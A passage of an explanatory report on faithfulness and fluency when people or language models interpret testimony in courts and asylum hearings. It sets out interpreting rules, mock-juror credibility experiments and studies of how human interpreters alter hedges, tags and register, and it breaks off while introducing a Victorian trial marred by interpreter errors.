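# Faithfulness and fluency when language models interpret in legal and asylum hearings

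## What does it mean to interpret testimony faithfully?

Legal interpreting is the spoken translation of what people say in courts, tribunals and government offices. An interpreter translates each question and then the answer. The interpreter's version of one utterance is a *rendition*. Software now does some of this work using speech recognition and language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce likely sentences. In *machine interpreting*, software translates speech into speech or text during a live exchange.

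*Faithfulness* is how fully an interpreter's rendition keeps what the speaker said and how they said it. *Fluency* is how natural and well formed the rendition sounds in the target language (the one the interpreter translates into), whatever the source was like. People usually want both and can have both. This is harder with testimony because witnesses hesitate, trail off and correct themselves, and a faithful rendition of a muddled answer should also be muddled.

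### Who speaks through an interpreter

In a criminal trial, an interpreter may interpret for a defendant, who needs to follow the whole proceeding, or for a witness, who only needs to understand and answer questions. In *The Bilingual Courtroom*, Berk-Seligson found from the logbooks of American courthouses that defendants also need interpreters at bail hearings, pleas and sentencings. Spanish is by far the most common language in those records. Federal district courts used Spanish interpreters 43,166 times in fiscal year 1986, and interpreters for Haitian Creole, the next most common language, 381 times. That is one reason so much of the research and so many of the examples involve Spanish.

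An immigration court decides whether the government may remove someone from the country. The government pays for the interpreter in these courts, according to *Interpreters*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's immigration court practice manual.

People who apply for asylum when they are not already in removal proceedings file with U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), where an asylum officer interviews them. During the pandemic, the agency supplied interpreters by telephone. Since September 13, 2023, applicants who want to speak another language have had to bring their own interpreter, as the agency announced in *Affirmative Asylum Applicants Must Provide Interpreters Starting Sept. 13*. Fewer applicants may now be interviewed, because a rule that USCIS (2026) put into effect on July 28 lets officers send some applications straight to immigration court without an interview,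 though the agency still interviews people before it grants or denies asylum. USCIS estimates that the change could affect about 132,000 new applications a year. Those applicants would first tell their story aloud before a judge, through an interpreter arranged by the court.

In all these settings, an *adjudicator* (a judge, juror, tribunal member or asylum officer) decides on the testimony. Most adjudicators don't know the speaker's language, so for them the rendition is the evidence. It usually becomes the record as well. In California, the court reporter takes down only the interpreter's words. Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*, a handbook for defence lawyers, advises counsel to try to tape the hearing because the reporter's transcript contains only the English questions and answers. Without a recording, a lawyer on appeal has no original to check the English against.

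### Some terms for how people talk

Interpreters work in two main modes. In *consecutive interpreting*, the interpreter speaks after the speaker pauses, as when a witness finishes an answer and the jury then hears it in English. In *simultaneous interpreting*, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, as when an interpreter murmurs the prosecutor's speech to a defendant in the defendant's language.

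*Manner of speech* means the features that show how someone said something. A *disfluency* is a break in the flow, such as a filled pause, a false start, a self-repair or a repetition ("I, I, I didn't see it"). A *hedge* weakens the speaker's commitment to a statement, like "maybe" in "maybe it was Tuesday." A *discourse marker* is a small word that shows how an utterance relates to what came before, like "well" in "Well, he left." *Register* is the level of formality or social style. "What did you observe the subject do subsequently?" and "What did you see him do next?" ask for the same information in different registers.

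*Ambiguity* is part of an utterance's meaning. An utterance is ambiguous when listeners can reasonably understand it in more than one way. A lawyer who asks "Where did the car hit you?" may be asking where the accident happened or which part of the body the car hit.

### The duty to keep everything

Courts and professional bodies broadly agree that the interpreter must render everything, including how the speaker said it, without adding, omitting or improving anything. The U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* require interpreters in federal courts to keep the speaker's level of language and not to change, leave out, add or explain anything. Australia's Recommended National Standards are more explicit about manner. *Interpreting the Manner of Speech in courts* (Yi, 2023) quotes their formula, "accuracy of content and manner,"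 which includes tone and register. Queensland Courts (2025) adopted parts of those standards and put the duty of accuracy above any duty the interpreter owes to the party who hired them.

General wording like this leaves a lot open, and the state manuals are more useful because they give examples. Under the California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025), interpreters should keep all repetitions, false starts, fragments and fillers, so that the rendition sounds as if the speaker had spoken the target language. If a witness describes "a very large, gigantic, enormous car", the interpreter should keep all three adjectives. The interpreter should also keep any mistakes the speaker makes.

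The ban on adding is just as strict. The Washington State Administrative Office of the Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021) bars interpreters from changing "Uh-huh" to "Yes," adding "Your Honor" to a bare "No," or inserting an "I think" that the witness never said. They also may not offer two translations of one word, such as "eyeglasses or spectacles," since the jury might think the witness had wavered between them. Interpreters who misspeak must announce an "interpreter correction" so that the mistake is not recorded as the witness's.

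Interpreters are expected to preserve a speaker's manner because adjudicators draw conclusions from it. The Washington State Administrative Office of the Courts wants interpreters to keep false starts because they indicate how certain the speaker is, and fillers because they help a jury assess credibility. Its one exception is that interpreters should not imitate a stutter, which listeners can hear for themselves. Researchers have tested how much false starts and fillers affect whether a speaker is believed.

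The guidance is less clear on how far the duty extends to tone of voice. Yi reads the Australian standards as requiring the interpreter to preserve a speaker's hesitant or confident tone. The California Courts warn interpreters against copying gestures or being overly dramatic to convey emotion. An interpreter could probably satisfy both by sounding unsure without acting it out, but the two are hard to tell apart, and most of the detailed examples concern words.

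Although interpreters should add nothing to the testimony, they sometimes have to interrupt it. Interpreters who didn't hear or understand something must ask for a repetition rather than guess. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Working with Interpreters (GPN-INTERP)*, an interpreter who notices a possible cross-cultural misunderstanding should ask the judge for permission to raise it.

### The conduit picture and its critics

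Courts tend to think of the interpreter as a conduit that carries words from one language to the other unchanged. Berk-Seligson, who recorded 114 hours of interpreted proceedings, reports that court staff assume the interpreter is "nothing short of a machine." This view has even shaped how interpreters speak in court. When a witness says "I," the interpreter says "I," and interpreters who need to speak for themselves have to refer to themselves as "the interpreter."

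Whether an interpreter's words count as the speaker's own also matters legally. Suppose a suspect makes a statement to the police through an interpreter, and the prosecution wants to use the English version. A court can treat the English words as the suspect's statement if they count as the suspect's own, but they look more like a report of a statement if they count as the interpreter's. Ito (2016), in *Who Is the Declarant of the English Translation*, developed a version of the conduit theory on which the suspect must be the person who legally made the English statement.

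People who study interpreters at work doubt that an interpreter can simply pass on a speaker's words unchanged. Berk-Seligson argued that the output can never be perfect, because the problems are inherent in the process. An interpreter can make an answer harsher or softer, mostly without noticing. Hale, in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, describes how researchers came to reject literal, word-for-word translation as a myth. What an utterance means depends on who says it, to whom and in what situation, so at nearly every turn the interpreter has to work out what the speaker is doing with the words and choose words that do the same thing in the other language.

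One of Hale's examples, taken from work by Mason and Stewart, shows how such a choice goes wrong. An Italian father is negotiating through his daughter and tells her to call the other man an idiot. She says, "My father won't accept your offer." Hale grants that she kept the point of the remark, since the father was turning the offer down. But she lost its force and its likely effect, which was to insult the man and perhaps provoke an insult in return. A listener who understood only the English would think the father was negotiating politely.

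Another of their cases shows that faithfulness sometimes requires adding a word the speaker never used. A witness in the O.J. Simpson trial said in Spanish that she was not going to call at one in the morning about a plane reservation. She meant that the lawyer's question was unreasonable. Mason and Stewart argued that English needs an extra word to convey her scorn, such as "hardly" in "I'm hardly going to phone at one in the morning."

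Courts often concede in their own guidance that an interpreter is more than a conduit. The Delaware Courts note that the strict rules require interpreters to account for every word and every other element of meaning, which people misread as a demand for literal translation. Court manuals also sometimes differ on how to make the choices that interpreting involves. When the target language has no matching idiom, the California Courts want a literal rendition, while the Washington State Administrative Office of the Courts wants the meaning. If a witness answers a question in English, a California interpreter repeats the English for the court reporter, but a Washington interpreter stays silent when the witness gives a whole phrase in English.

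The conduit picture is still a good rule about loyalty: the interpreter should not advise the witness, tidy up the answer or take a side. But a court makes a mistake when it treats the rule as a description of interpreting and concludes that the English on the record simply is what the witness said.

### "Two, no, three"

Suppose an asylum officer asks how many men came to the house, and the applicant answers:

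*Pues... eh... creo que eran dos, no, tres.*

A faithful rendition would be "Well... uh... I think there were two, no, three." A fluent one would be "There were three." The second is good English, and the number is the one the applicant ended on. Compared with the original, though, it has lost:

- the discourse marker *pues*, with which the applicant eased into the answer;
- the filled pause *eh*;
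- the hedge *creo que*, "I think";
- the first number, two, and the fact that the applicant gave it and then took it back.

The fluent version turns a hedged answer into a flat assertion. Suppose the written application mentions two men. An officer who heard the fluent version has a contradiction between two firm statements, while one who heard the faithful version has an applicant who was unsure whether there were two or three, and may well ask a follow-up question. The smoothing can also help the speaker. In a criminal trial, a defence lawyer who hears only "There were three" has no reason to press an eyewitness who was in fact wavering. In both cases, a listener who doesn't speak Spanish may notice the pause but can't tell that *creo que* was a hedge, and the transcript will read "There were three."

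Keeping one hedge doesn't necessarily make an interpretation faithful, either. The Delaware Courts give the example of a witness who says "I, well, I don't know ... I suppose" before saying "yes, I think I saw him there." They advise that interpreting this as "I think I saw him there" is not good enough, because it drops most of the uncertainty.

People often use "changing what the witness said" to mean three different things, which it helps to separate. One is an error of content, which gives the listener different facts. If the applicant said there were three men but never said who they were, "There were two" and "There were three soldiers" would both be errors of content.

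A change of manner keeps the facts but alters how the speaker put them, and "There were three" is mainly a change of this kind. Yi classes hedges and self-corrections as features of style, but a person who says they think there were three commits to less than a person who says there were three, so dropping the hedge seems to lose some substance too. The abandoned "two" is arguably content as well.

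A necessary adaptation is a change the interpreter has to make because the two languages work differently. *Eran dos* has no expressed subject, and an English sentence needs one, so the interpreter supplies "there." *Pues* has no single English equivalent, but "well" is a reasonable choice. Sometimes the adaptation looks like a reversal. Hale describes an Aboriginal witness in Australia who was testifying in English. Counsel asked, "But the old man didn't go in the boat, did he?" The witness said "Yes," meaning it was true that the man did not go. Hale notes that in languages that work this way, an interpreter has to convey the speaker's intention instead of translating "yes" literally.

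Interpreters can easily use adaptation as an excuse to tidy up testimony, so it needs a limit. The Washington State Administrative Office of the Courts sets a fairly good one, which is that interpreters should stay as close to verbatim as English style, syntax and grammar allow. Some Spanish repetition only marks emphasis or continuing action, so "she was talking and talking" may become "she kept on talking." But the interpreter should keep the hesitation in "two, no, three," because English speakers correct themselves in the same way. When the target language forces a choice that the speaker didn't make, the interpreter is supposed to ask. For example, the Spanish *sus ojos* can mean your, his, her or their eyes, and English has no neutral word for *sus*.

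Even with this limit, a feature kept in translation can affect listeners differently. Hale notes that Spanish speakers use *señor* far more often than English speakers use "sir," and mostly to get attention. An interpreter who translated every *señor* as "sir" might make an ordinary witness sound oddly deferential.

Much machine interpreting uses a *cascaded system*, in which separate programs run in sequence. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text, a translation model translates the text, and a synthetic voice often reads the translation aloud. Each program receives only the previous program's output, so if the recogniser leaves out a hesitation such as *eh*, the translation model cannot translate it.

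## Does the way testimony is rendered change whether it is believed?

In most experiments, it does. Listeners usually think less of a witness when they hear the same facts in a hesitant style rather than a direct one, whether the hesitation comes from the witness or from an interpreter. The effect on verdicts is much less certain. Almost all of the evidence also comes from mock jurors, people recruited to play the part of a jury.

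### Powerful and powerless speech

The experiments that began this research did not involve interpreters. In the summer of 1974, researchers recorded every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, collecting more than 150 hours of courtroom speech. In *The Power of Language* (1978), Conley, O'Barr and Lind used these recordings to identify a style they called "powerless" because poor and uneducated witnesses used it most. Women also used it more than men. It combines hedges, hesitations such as "uh" and "well," rising intonation on plain statements, polite forms such as "sir," and many intensifiers such as "definitely." Expert witnesses and well-educated men tended to speak in a "powerful" style, which has few of these features. Asked how long she stayed before an ambulance came, a powerless speaker might say, "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes,"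 while a powerful speaker would say, "Twenty minutes."

To test whether this mattered, the researchers had two actors, a man and a woman, each record a real witness's powerless testimony, then record it again with the same facts but most of the powerless features removed. The woman's powerless tape had 22 hedges and 73 hesitations, and her powerful tape had 2 and 13. Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one of the four tapes and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

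| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The powerful version did better on every question. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant, and the other, how convincing the woman was, narrowly missed the usual threshold. Even the powerless witnesses scored above zero for telling the truth, so listeners leaned towards believing them, but less firmly.

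The design's main weakness is that the tapes varied every feature of style at once, so they can't show whether the hedges, the hesitations or the intensifiers made the testimony less believable. The distinction matters because an interpreter can change only part of the style, for example by dropping every "uh" but keeping every "I think". *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) tested only hedges and hesitations, in a simulated trial. Speakers who used few of either got the best ratings for authoritativeness and attractiveness, and the two features also affected how guilty listeners thought the defendant was.

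Conley and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sets of jury instructions to see whether a judge could get jurors to ignore style. The most detailed set warned that some people habitually start sentences with phrases like "I think that," and that a witness who did so might be cautious, ignorant or evasive. Listeners who got this warning rated the man 2.76 for being convincing in the powerful style and 0.19 in the powerless style, a slightly larger gap than under the standard instructions. If a court learns that an interpreter has altered a witness's style, a warning probably can't repair the harm.

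### When the interpreter changes the style

When a witness speaks through an interpreter, jurors who don't know the witness's language react to the interpreter's style. Berk-Seligson (2002), in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, tested this with Spanish testimony interpreted into English. She found that an interpreter could make a witness more or less polite and so change the impression that mock jurors formed. The changes can be tiny, such as "No, sir" for a bare "No." The Open University's *Exploring languages and cultures* summarises mock-juror findings on this and three other features of interpreted Spanish testimony:

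- Jurors thought better of witnesses who said "sir" or "ma'am" in the English version.
- They also preferred witnesses whose interpreter used more formal English than the original Spanish.
- They generally thought witnesses less intelligent or less trustworthy when the interpreter used the passive voice ("the bag was left there") instead of the active ("I left the bag there").
- They took hedges and words like "well" as signs of uncertainty.

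Seen this way, Washington's ban on adding "Your Honor" to a witness's "No" is less fussy than it looks.

The politeness result may be compatible with the North Carolina work, even though "sir" was one of the marks of powerless speech in that work. The powerless tapes contained only three or four "sirs" but dozens of hesitations, and the hesitations could easily have outweighed any benefit from politeness.

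Formality can also hurt a witness. Conley and colleagues noticed that some witnesses tried to speak more formally than they could manage, like the ambulance attendant who said "seventy-two hours" for three days and "comatose" for someone who had only been knocked out. In a further experiment, listeners rated a man's competence at 2.19 when he spoke ordinary formal English and −0.09 when he overreached. An interpreter who makes a witness sound more formal therefore probably helps, as long as the result sounds natural for that person.

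Angermeyer (2005), in *Book Review*, describes two sets of matched-guise tests from Hale's book *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*. In these tests, people rate recordings that share the same content but differ in the feature under study. Spanish-English bilinguals gave significantly different ratings to witnesses' original answers and the interpreters' versions of them. English-speaking law students also rated stylistically different English versions of the same answer differently, and both groups preferred powerful speech.

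Hale's most useful result is that listeners rated renditions that kept the powerless features much as they rated the originals. This is some of the best evidence that keeping a witness's manner achieves the aim of court rules, which is for an English-speaking listener to form roughly the same impression as a Spanish-speaking listener would.

Angermeyer argues that low ratings for powerless speech come from stereotypes about how certain people talk, and don't show that those people are less honest or intelligent. The experiments can't settle this, because they measured what listeners believed, not whether they were right.

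### Whose witness hesitates

*Well…ah…* (Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues, 2000) measured verdicts as well as impressions. A prosecution witness testified either in English or in Spanish through an interpreter, with or without hedges and hesitations. When the testimony came through the interpreter, jurors convicted the defendant 47% of the time if the witness didn't hedge or hesitate and 34% if he did. Whether the witness used English or Spanish made no difference to the verdicts.

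The size of the effect depended on the juror's dominant language, which makes the result much harder to interpret. Most of the jurors were either Spanish-dominant or equally fluent in both languages, so they could listen to the witness directly. Monitor on Psychology (2012) reported a preliminary finding that bilingual jurors rely on the original Spanish rather than the interpreter. If that happened here, many of the jurors were reacting to hesitations in Spanish, and the gap between 47% and 34% does not cleanly measure the effect of the interpreter's English. It would be a mistake to quote the two figures as the effect of a smoothed rendition in an ordinary courtroom.

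In the experiment, the witness's hesitation helped the defendant because the witness was testifying against him. An interpreter who habitually removes hesitation would make such a witness more persuasive, and so hurt the defendant. The same habit would help a defendant who testified hesitantly himself.

The habit could help or harm an asylum applicant. On these findings, a flat "There were three" would make a better impression at the time, but it could later clash with the written application. None of these experiments could have detected that harm, because the researchers deliberately kept the facts the same in every version.

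### The effect of having an interpreter at all

An interpreter can change how jurors see a witness even without altering the testimony, although the results are mixed. In a 1986 experiment by Stephan and Stephan, American students judged Spanish- and Thai-speaking defendants more culpable when they heard the testimony through an interpreter than when they heard it in English. Students from the defendant's own ethnic group showed less of this bias. But the interpreter spoke in a neutral tone without the defendant's inflections, so the students may have been reacting to the flat delivery. The bias shrank or disappeared when the judge told them to ignore the fact that the testimony was translated. Instructions had not removed the effect of powerless speech, perhaps because people find it easier to set aside a prejudice that someone has named than an impression they don't know they are forming.

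Shuman, Stokes and Martinez found the opposite in 2011. People from the Dallas County jury pool watched a ten-minute video of a personal injury case and awarded the plaintiff more money when he spoke through an interpreter. In *Defending Yourself Through Someone Else*, mock jurors watched video testimony from a defendant accused of robbery or sexual assault, and interpreting made no overall difference to how they saw him.

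Even verbatim interpreting can change how a witness comes across. In *Mock jurors' perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter*, 302 English speakers and 464 Spanish speakers listened to mock interviews with a 7-year-old and a 14-year-old, half of them through an interpreter. Participants rated the interpreted children as calmer and more comfortable with the interviewer. An adjudicator looking for signs of distress might therefore miss them even when every word is interpreted.

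The mode of interpreting may partly explain such effects. In *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments*, Hale, Martschuk and colleagues (2017) showed 447 mock jurors in Australia a simulated trial in which the accused testified in English, in Spanish with consecutive interpreting, or in Spanish with simultaneous interpreting. Actors played all the parts, including the interpreter, so the interpreter's words were the same in both modes. Jurors found consecutive interpreting more distracting, but with it they had a significantly better opinion of the accused's evidence and found the prosecution less convincing. The mode did not affect the verdict.

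Hale's group then ran a more realistic version with working interpreters, published in 2024. They staged 12 live trials for drug possession in a real Sydney courtroom, in front of 240 mock jurors in 24 juries. Four trials used Spanish, four used Mandarin, and in the other four the same two actors played the defendant in English. Jurors rated the defendant's credibility from 1 to 7. The actor in the Spanish trials scored 3.67 in English, 3.95 with simultaneous interpreting and 4.50 with consecutive. The actor in the Mandarin trials scored lower, but the scores rose in the same order, at 2.75, 3.07 and 3.66.

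The difference between the two defendants is weak evidence of any difference between Spanish and Mandarin, because it also appeared when both men spoke English, and the researchers noted that the actor in the Mandarin trials tended to overact. The evidence for an advantage from consecutive interpreting is stronger, since the advantage appeared with both actors and repeated the 2017 result. The researchers suspect that jurors' view of the interpreter affects their view of the defendant. Jurors who thought the interpreter credible also tended to think the defendant credible, but only in consecutive mode, where they could see the interpreter. In simultaneous mode the interpreter sat in a booth, out of sight.

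The Sydney trials also showed how poorly jurors judge an interpreter's accuracy. Independent assessors gave the Mandarin interpreters an average of 75% for their interpreting and the Spanish interpreters 64%, yet jurors had more doubts about the Mandarin interpreters. This difference vanished once the researchers accounted for the interpreters' English, which was better among the Spanish interpreters. Eight interpreters is a small sample, and the correlation between good English and jurors' doubt was modest (−0.27, where −1 would be perfect). But this may be the most worrying result for machine interpreting, because the jurors seem to have used fluency as a stand-in for faithfulness, and fluent English is what language models are best at.

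Evidence on the effect of an interpreter's accent is mixed. Hale, Bond and Sutton (2011), in *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*, played ten-minute recordings of interpreted testimony to 224 mock jurors in Western Sydney. The interpretations followed a script, so only the accent and the source language (Arabic, Mandarin or Spanish) varied. Jurors rated witnesses as more credible, honest, trustworthy and persuasive when the interpreter had a foreign accent, and they were less likely to convict. In the later live trials, foreign-accented English seemed to count against the defendant. The make-up of the juries may explain the difference. Bilingual jurors, who may have had accents themselves, made up nearly two-thirds of the 2011 jurors but fewer than a third of those in the live trials.

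### Asylum officers and immigration judges

All of this evidence comes from simulated trials, many of them short, with actors as witnesses and Spanish as the usual foreign language. The listeners were students or members of the public. Asylum officers hear applicants' accounts regularly, can ask follow-up questions and often have little else to go on. There appears to be no published experiment comparing the decisions of real asylum officers or immigration judges who were given different renditions of the same testimony.

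The nearest substitute for a direct test is a study that varied the applicant's behaviour and involved no interpreter. For *The importance of looking credible*, Rogers, Fox and Herlihy (2014) filmed one actor giving the same fictional asylum interview in four ways. He showed signs of post-traumatic stress (such as staring into space, losing his train of thought and becoming agitated), behaviour associated with lying (including a higher pitch and longer pauses after direct questions), both, or little of either. The researchers expected the signs of trauma to make him less credible, because people easily mistake them for signs of deceit. But the 118 students who rated the interviews found the version with trauma signs alone significantly more credible than the version that combined both. The students seemed to want his emotions to match his story.

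*Perceived credibility of asylum claimants* (2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment with 128 people acting as decision-makers. Participants rated an asylum seeker with post-traumatic stress as more credible when he or she showed fear and distress. Participants who themselves felt anger, sadness, disgust or compassion also gave higher ratings than those who felt nothing.

These results suggest a risk that the jury studies would not detect. Smooth, confident answers usually help the speaker in courtroom experiments, but an asylum applicant whose account of torture is interpreted into smooth, confident English may strike an officer as unmoved. Nobody seems to have tested this with interpreted speech, and an officer who can see the applicant crying may not care how composed the English sounds.

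Records of real decisions at least show that officials pay attention to how applicants speak and behave. *Psychological assumptions underlying credibility assessments in Finnish asylum determinations* examined 56 cases and found that officials held assumptions about how truthful applicants present their claims. *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases* reports that German courts rely partly on applicants' conduct, which research has discredited as a guide to honesty, and too rarely consider that the interpreter may have made a mistake. The National Communication Association's *The Role of Speech in Seeking Asylum in the U.S* (2009) lists clarity and fluency of speech among the factors on which immigration judges increasingly base their rulings.

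Some courts make allowances for interpreting, but their caution can count against the witness. *Swedish Courts' Evaluations of Interpreter-Mediated Child Investigative Interviews* covers judgments that discussed how an interpreter's presence had affected the testimony of 39 children. In 19 of them, the court said it had to treat the child's statement with caution because of the interpreting. The courts found three of the children less credible because of the interpreting and gave less weight to the testimony of six.

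## How do human interpreters change testimony in court?

Courts have some reason to treat interpreted testimony with caution. In recordings of real hearings, interpreters altered about half of certain kinds of question, and they made witnesses' answers sometimes more hesitant than the originals and sometimes less. A court that rejects a machine interpreter will usually use a human one instead, so it should compare the machine with what human interpreters actually do, not with the perfect rendition that court rules describe.

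Most of the evidence comes from Spanish-English hearings in the United States and Australia. Berk-Seligson spent seven months observing and taping proceedings in federal, state and municipal courts in the United States, and her 114 hours of recordings cover 18 interpreters. Hale studied court cases in New South Wales. Her largest counts cover 1,957 questions and 1,379 answers, and her book *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* contains 168 courtroom extracts.

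These interpreters were fairly competent. Hale notes in her review of the research that both countries generally required them to pass an examination, though very few had any formal training. She also warns that researchers often publish only the failures, which has led many people to conclude that accurate interpreting is impossible. For this reason, the counts are a better guide than the examples.

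### Altered questions

An interpreter can change testimony by changing the question the witness is asked. In cross-examination, lawyers rely heavily on leading questions, which suggest the answer. The most forceful kinds are plain statements and statements ending in a tag such as "did you not?"

In one of Berk-Seligson's examples, a defence attorney said, "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" The interpreter asked in Spanish, "Did you make a report about this incident?", which turned the attorney's challenge into a request for information. If the witness then answers at length and in a friendly tone, a juror who heard the English question may wonder why he doesn't seem to notice that he is being challenged.

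Three researchers counted how often interpreters change questions, and Hale reports their results. Berk-Seligson followed one interpreter through 504 leading questions and judged half of the renditions inaccurate, because the interpreter either dropped the tag or other leading part or made the question more or less leading. Rigney examined 964 questions put to a single witness in the O.J. Simpson trial and found some deviation in 40.4% of the renditions, although that figure includes plain errors of content such as a wrong verb tense. Hale herself studied 13 interpreters, who left out the tag 52.12% of the time. Her figure is the most useful because the other two each cover only one interpreter.

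In some of those cases, however, the interpreters were right to omit the tag. English speakers can add a tag with a falling tone to express sarcastic suspicion, as in "So you just found it, did you?" According to Hale, any Spanish tag would turn this into a sincere question. She recommends dropping the tag and starting with *Así que* ("So"), as several of the interpreters did. Scoring interpreters on whether they kept each tag would count these correct choices as errors.

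Interpreters omitted discourse markers even more often than tags. Lawyers in Hale's cases often began questions with "well," "now" or "you see," which made the questions more confrontational in cross-examination. The interpreters left these words out almost every time. Fraser and Freedgood found the same thing in another study.

Interpreters also interfered with questions more openly. When a defence attorney in Berk-Seligson's recordings repeated the question "What was his destination?", the interpreter told him she had already translated it. He replied, "Try again." Cross-examiners repeat questions for emphasis or in the hope of a different answer, but the interpreter mistook the repetition for an oversight.

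### Altered answers

Interpreters also change the witness's style when they translate the answers into English. In one case a defendant said in Spanish, "It's a small house." The interpreter said, "Well, it's a small house." Berk-Seligson studied 27 witnesses and six interpreters and found that the interpreters tended to add hedges, hesitations, polite forms of address, extra explanation and words like "well." Many of these additions belong to the powerless style that made witnesses less convincing to mock jurors.

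In Hale's 1,379 answers, the English versions had considerably more hesitations and grammatical errors than the Spanish, but considerably fewer hedges, repetitions, fillers, discourse markers and instances of backtracking. These Australian interpreters therefore tended to drop hedges, unlike the American interpreters, who tended to add them.

The most likely explanation is that interpreters have different habits. When Hale examined interpreters individually, some consistently added powerless features, some consistently removed them, and others did both with no clear pattern. Berk-Seligson recorded only six interpreters, so most of them could easily have been ones who add these features. Hale concluded that interpreters were not systematically trying to copy the witness's style. Whether a witness sounds more or less sure than he was therefore depends a good deal on which interpreter the court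 books.

Omitting one word can make a witness look evasive. In the Simpson trial, a lawyer asked Rosa Lopez, "So you have not made a reservation?" She answered, "No, but I am going to do it as soon as I leave here." The interpreter said, "But I will make it as soon as I leave here." Without the "No," Lopez seemed to be dodging the question, and the lawyer began to ask it again. Mason and Stewart also noticed that the interpreter treated sentences with and without the pronoun *yo* ("I") the same way. Spanish speakers can usually leave *yo* out, so including it adds emphasis, which an interpreter has to convey in English by stressing a word or adding one such as "firmly."

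Berk-Seligson found that an interpreter can make testimony assign more or less blame than it did in the original language, or can remove a witness's attempts to place the blame elsewhere.

Register seems to change more consistently. Hale (1997), in *The treatment of register variation in court interpreting*, analysed 11 hours of interpreted testimony from four Local Court cases. The interpreters tended to raise the level of formality when they translated into English and lower it when they translated into Spanish. This made witnesses sound more educated to the court than they were, and lawyers sound plainer to the witnesses. Four cases alone would be thin evidence, but Brennan saw the same pattern with a very different pair of languages, English and British Sign Language. She studied three interpreters in Scottish courts, most of them untrained. When they signed to deaf witnesses, "assume"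 became "think," "effects" became "problems" and "incident" became "trouble." When they spoke for the witnesses in English, they tended to make casual language more formal.

"Incident" and "trouble" also show how changing the register can change the content. A witness who agrees that there was an "incident" concedes very little, but "trouble" suggests that somebody did something wrong.

### Fifty interpreters and one script

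Researchers can't isolate what makes an interpreter keep or drop a hedge from courtroom recordings alone, because the witness, lawyers and interpreter differ in each case. In *Specialised Experts in Court*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving 50 Mandarin-English interpreters in Australia the same simulated trial. Actors played the judge and lawyers in English, and a defendant accused of drug trafficking answered in Mandarin. The script had 50 turns, about half of them in cross-examination. All the interpreters had at least two years' experience of legal work and interpreted over Zoom.

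The researchers randomly assigned the interpreters to four groups in a 2×2 design. Half worked in consecutive mode and half in simultaneous mode, and within each mode some had sound only while others had sound and video.

They then scored ten features of manner, in two groups. One consisted of English discourse markers in the lawyers' questions and Mandarin particles in the defendant's answers. These particles are short words, such as *ba* and *ne*, that show the speaker's attitude to what he is saying. The other covered style, including fillers, hedges, emotional or vulgar expressions and shifts in register. They counted a feature only when it contributed something to the exchange. For example, they counted an "um" that showed hesitation, but not one that merely held the speaker's turn.

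Two raters gave each feature one of three scores. For the Mandarin hedge *wǒ juéde* ("I think"), the scoring worked like this:

| Score | General meaning | What happens to "I think" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Keeps the full force of the original | The English has an equivalent hedge |
| Partial | Keeps the meaning but weakens the force | The English is a statement without the force of a hedge |
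| Omitted or distorted | Loses, neutralises or changes the feature | The hedge has gone |

The raters agreed closely across more than 45,000 decisions (Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the two lower scores are hard to tell apart when an interpreter turns "I think there were three" into "There were three", because the change both produces a flat statement and removes the hedge. Anyone who borrows this rubric would need to define the difference between those scores more clearly.

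Consecutive interpreting preserved the witness's manner significantly better than simultaneous interpreting (p = .003). The mode accounted for about 17% of the variation in scores that the other factors did not explain, a substantial effect. But consecutive sessions took 40 to 45 minutes, compared with 15 to 20 for simultaneous ones, so a court that uses consecutive interpreting may have to sit for more than twice as long.

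In their text, Yi and colleagues call the difference between sound only and sound with video non-significant, but their table gives p = .016, below the usual .05 threshold. The other numbers in that row are consistent with .016, so the mistake is probably in the text. If so, interpreters who had video preserved the speakers' manner somewhat better, which would count against interpreting by telephone. However, several of the interpreters who had sound only said they concentrated better without a picture.

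More experienced interpreters were also more accurate. Years of experience correlated with accuracy at .375 for the lawyers' questions and .444 for the defendant's answers. Experience may not be the cause, though, because interpreters who are careful about manner may stay in the job longer.

Certification and specialised training did not predict accuracy, but the experiment was a poor test of either. Forty-eight of the 50 interpreters held the same level of certification, and 43 had a postgraduate qualification in interpreting or translation, which left few others for comparison. Yi and colleagues acknowledge the problem with certification, but their conclusion still attributes better performance to formal training as well as experience, which their figures don't support.

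The interpreters also rated three ways of handling manner, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They gave 4.32 to pragmatic equivalence, which means finding words that do the same job in the other language, 3.16 to literal rendering and 2.22 to omission. When they answered in their own words, 82% said they would reproduce discourse markers and features of style, and the other 18% said they would leave some out.

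Most of these interpreters agree with the court rules in principle, but their comments suggest how they come to depart from them in practice. One with 12 years in court reported keeping every "um" and "well" unless they "interfere with clarity." That exception would allow many of the omissions the rule forbids, since the rule is meant to preserve unclear speech. A less experienced interpreter admitted leaving out many of the "likes" and "uhs" because "we weren't sure if they mattered." Another kept every "um" after seeing barristers use these hesitations to press a witness harder.

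### Two hundred errors in one trial

Besides changing the manner of testimony, interpreters can get its content badly wrong. *Supreme Court trial continues despite interpreter making over 200 errors* (Robbie, 2026) describes a recent case in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia. A man faced 12 charges, including seven of aggravated servitude, over his alleged treatment of his former wife and their six children. His former wife was a key prosecution witness and testified in Arabic through a court-appointed interpreter.

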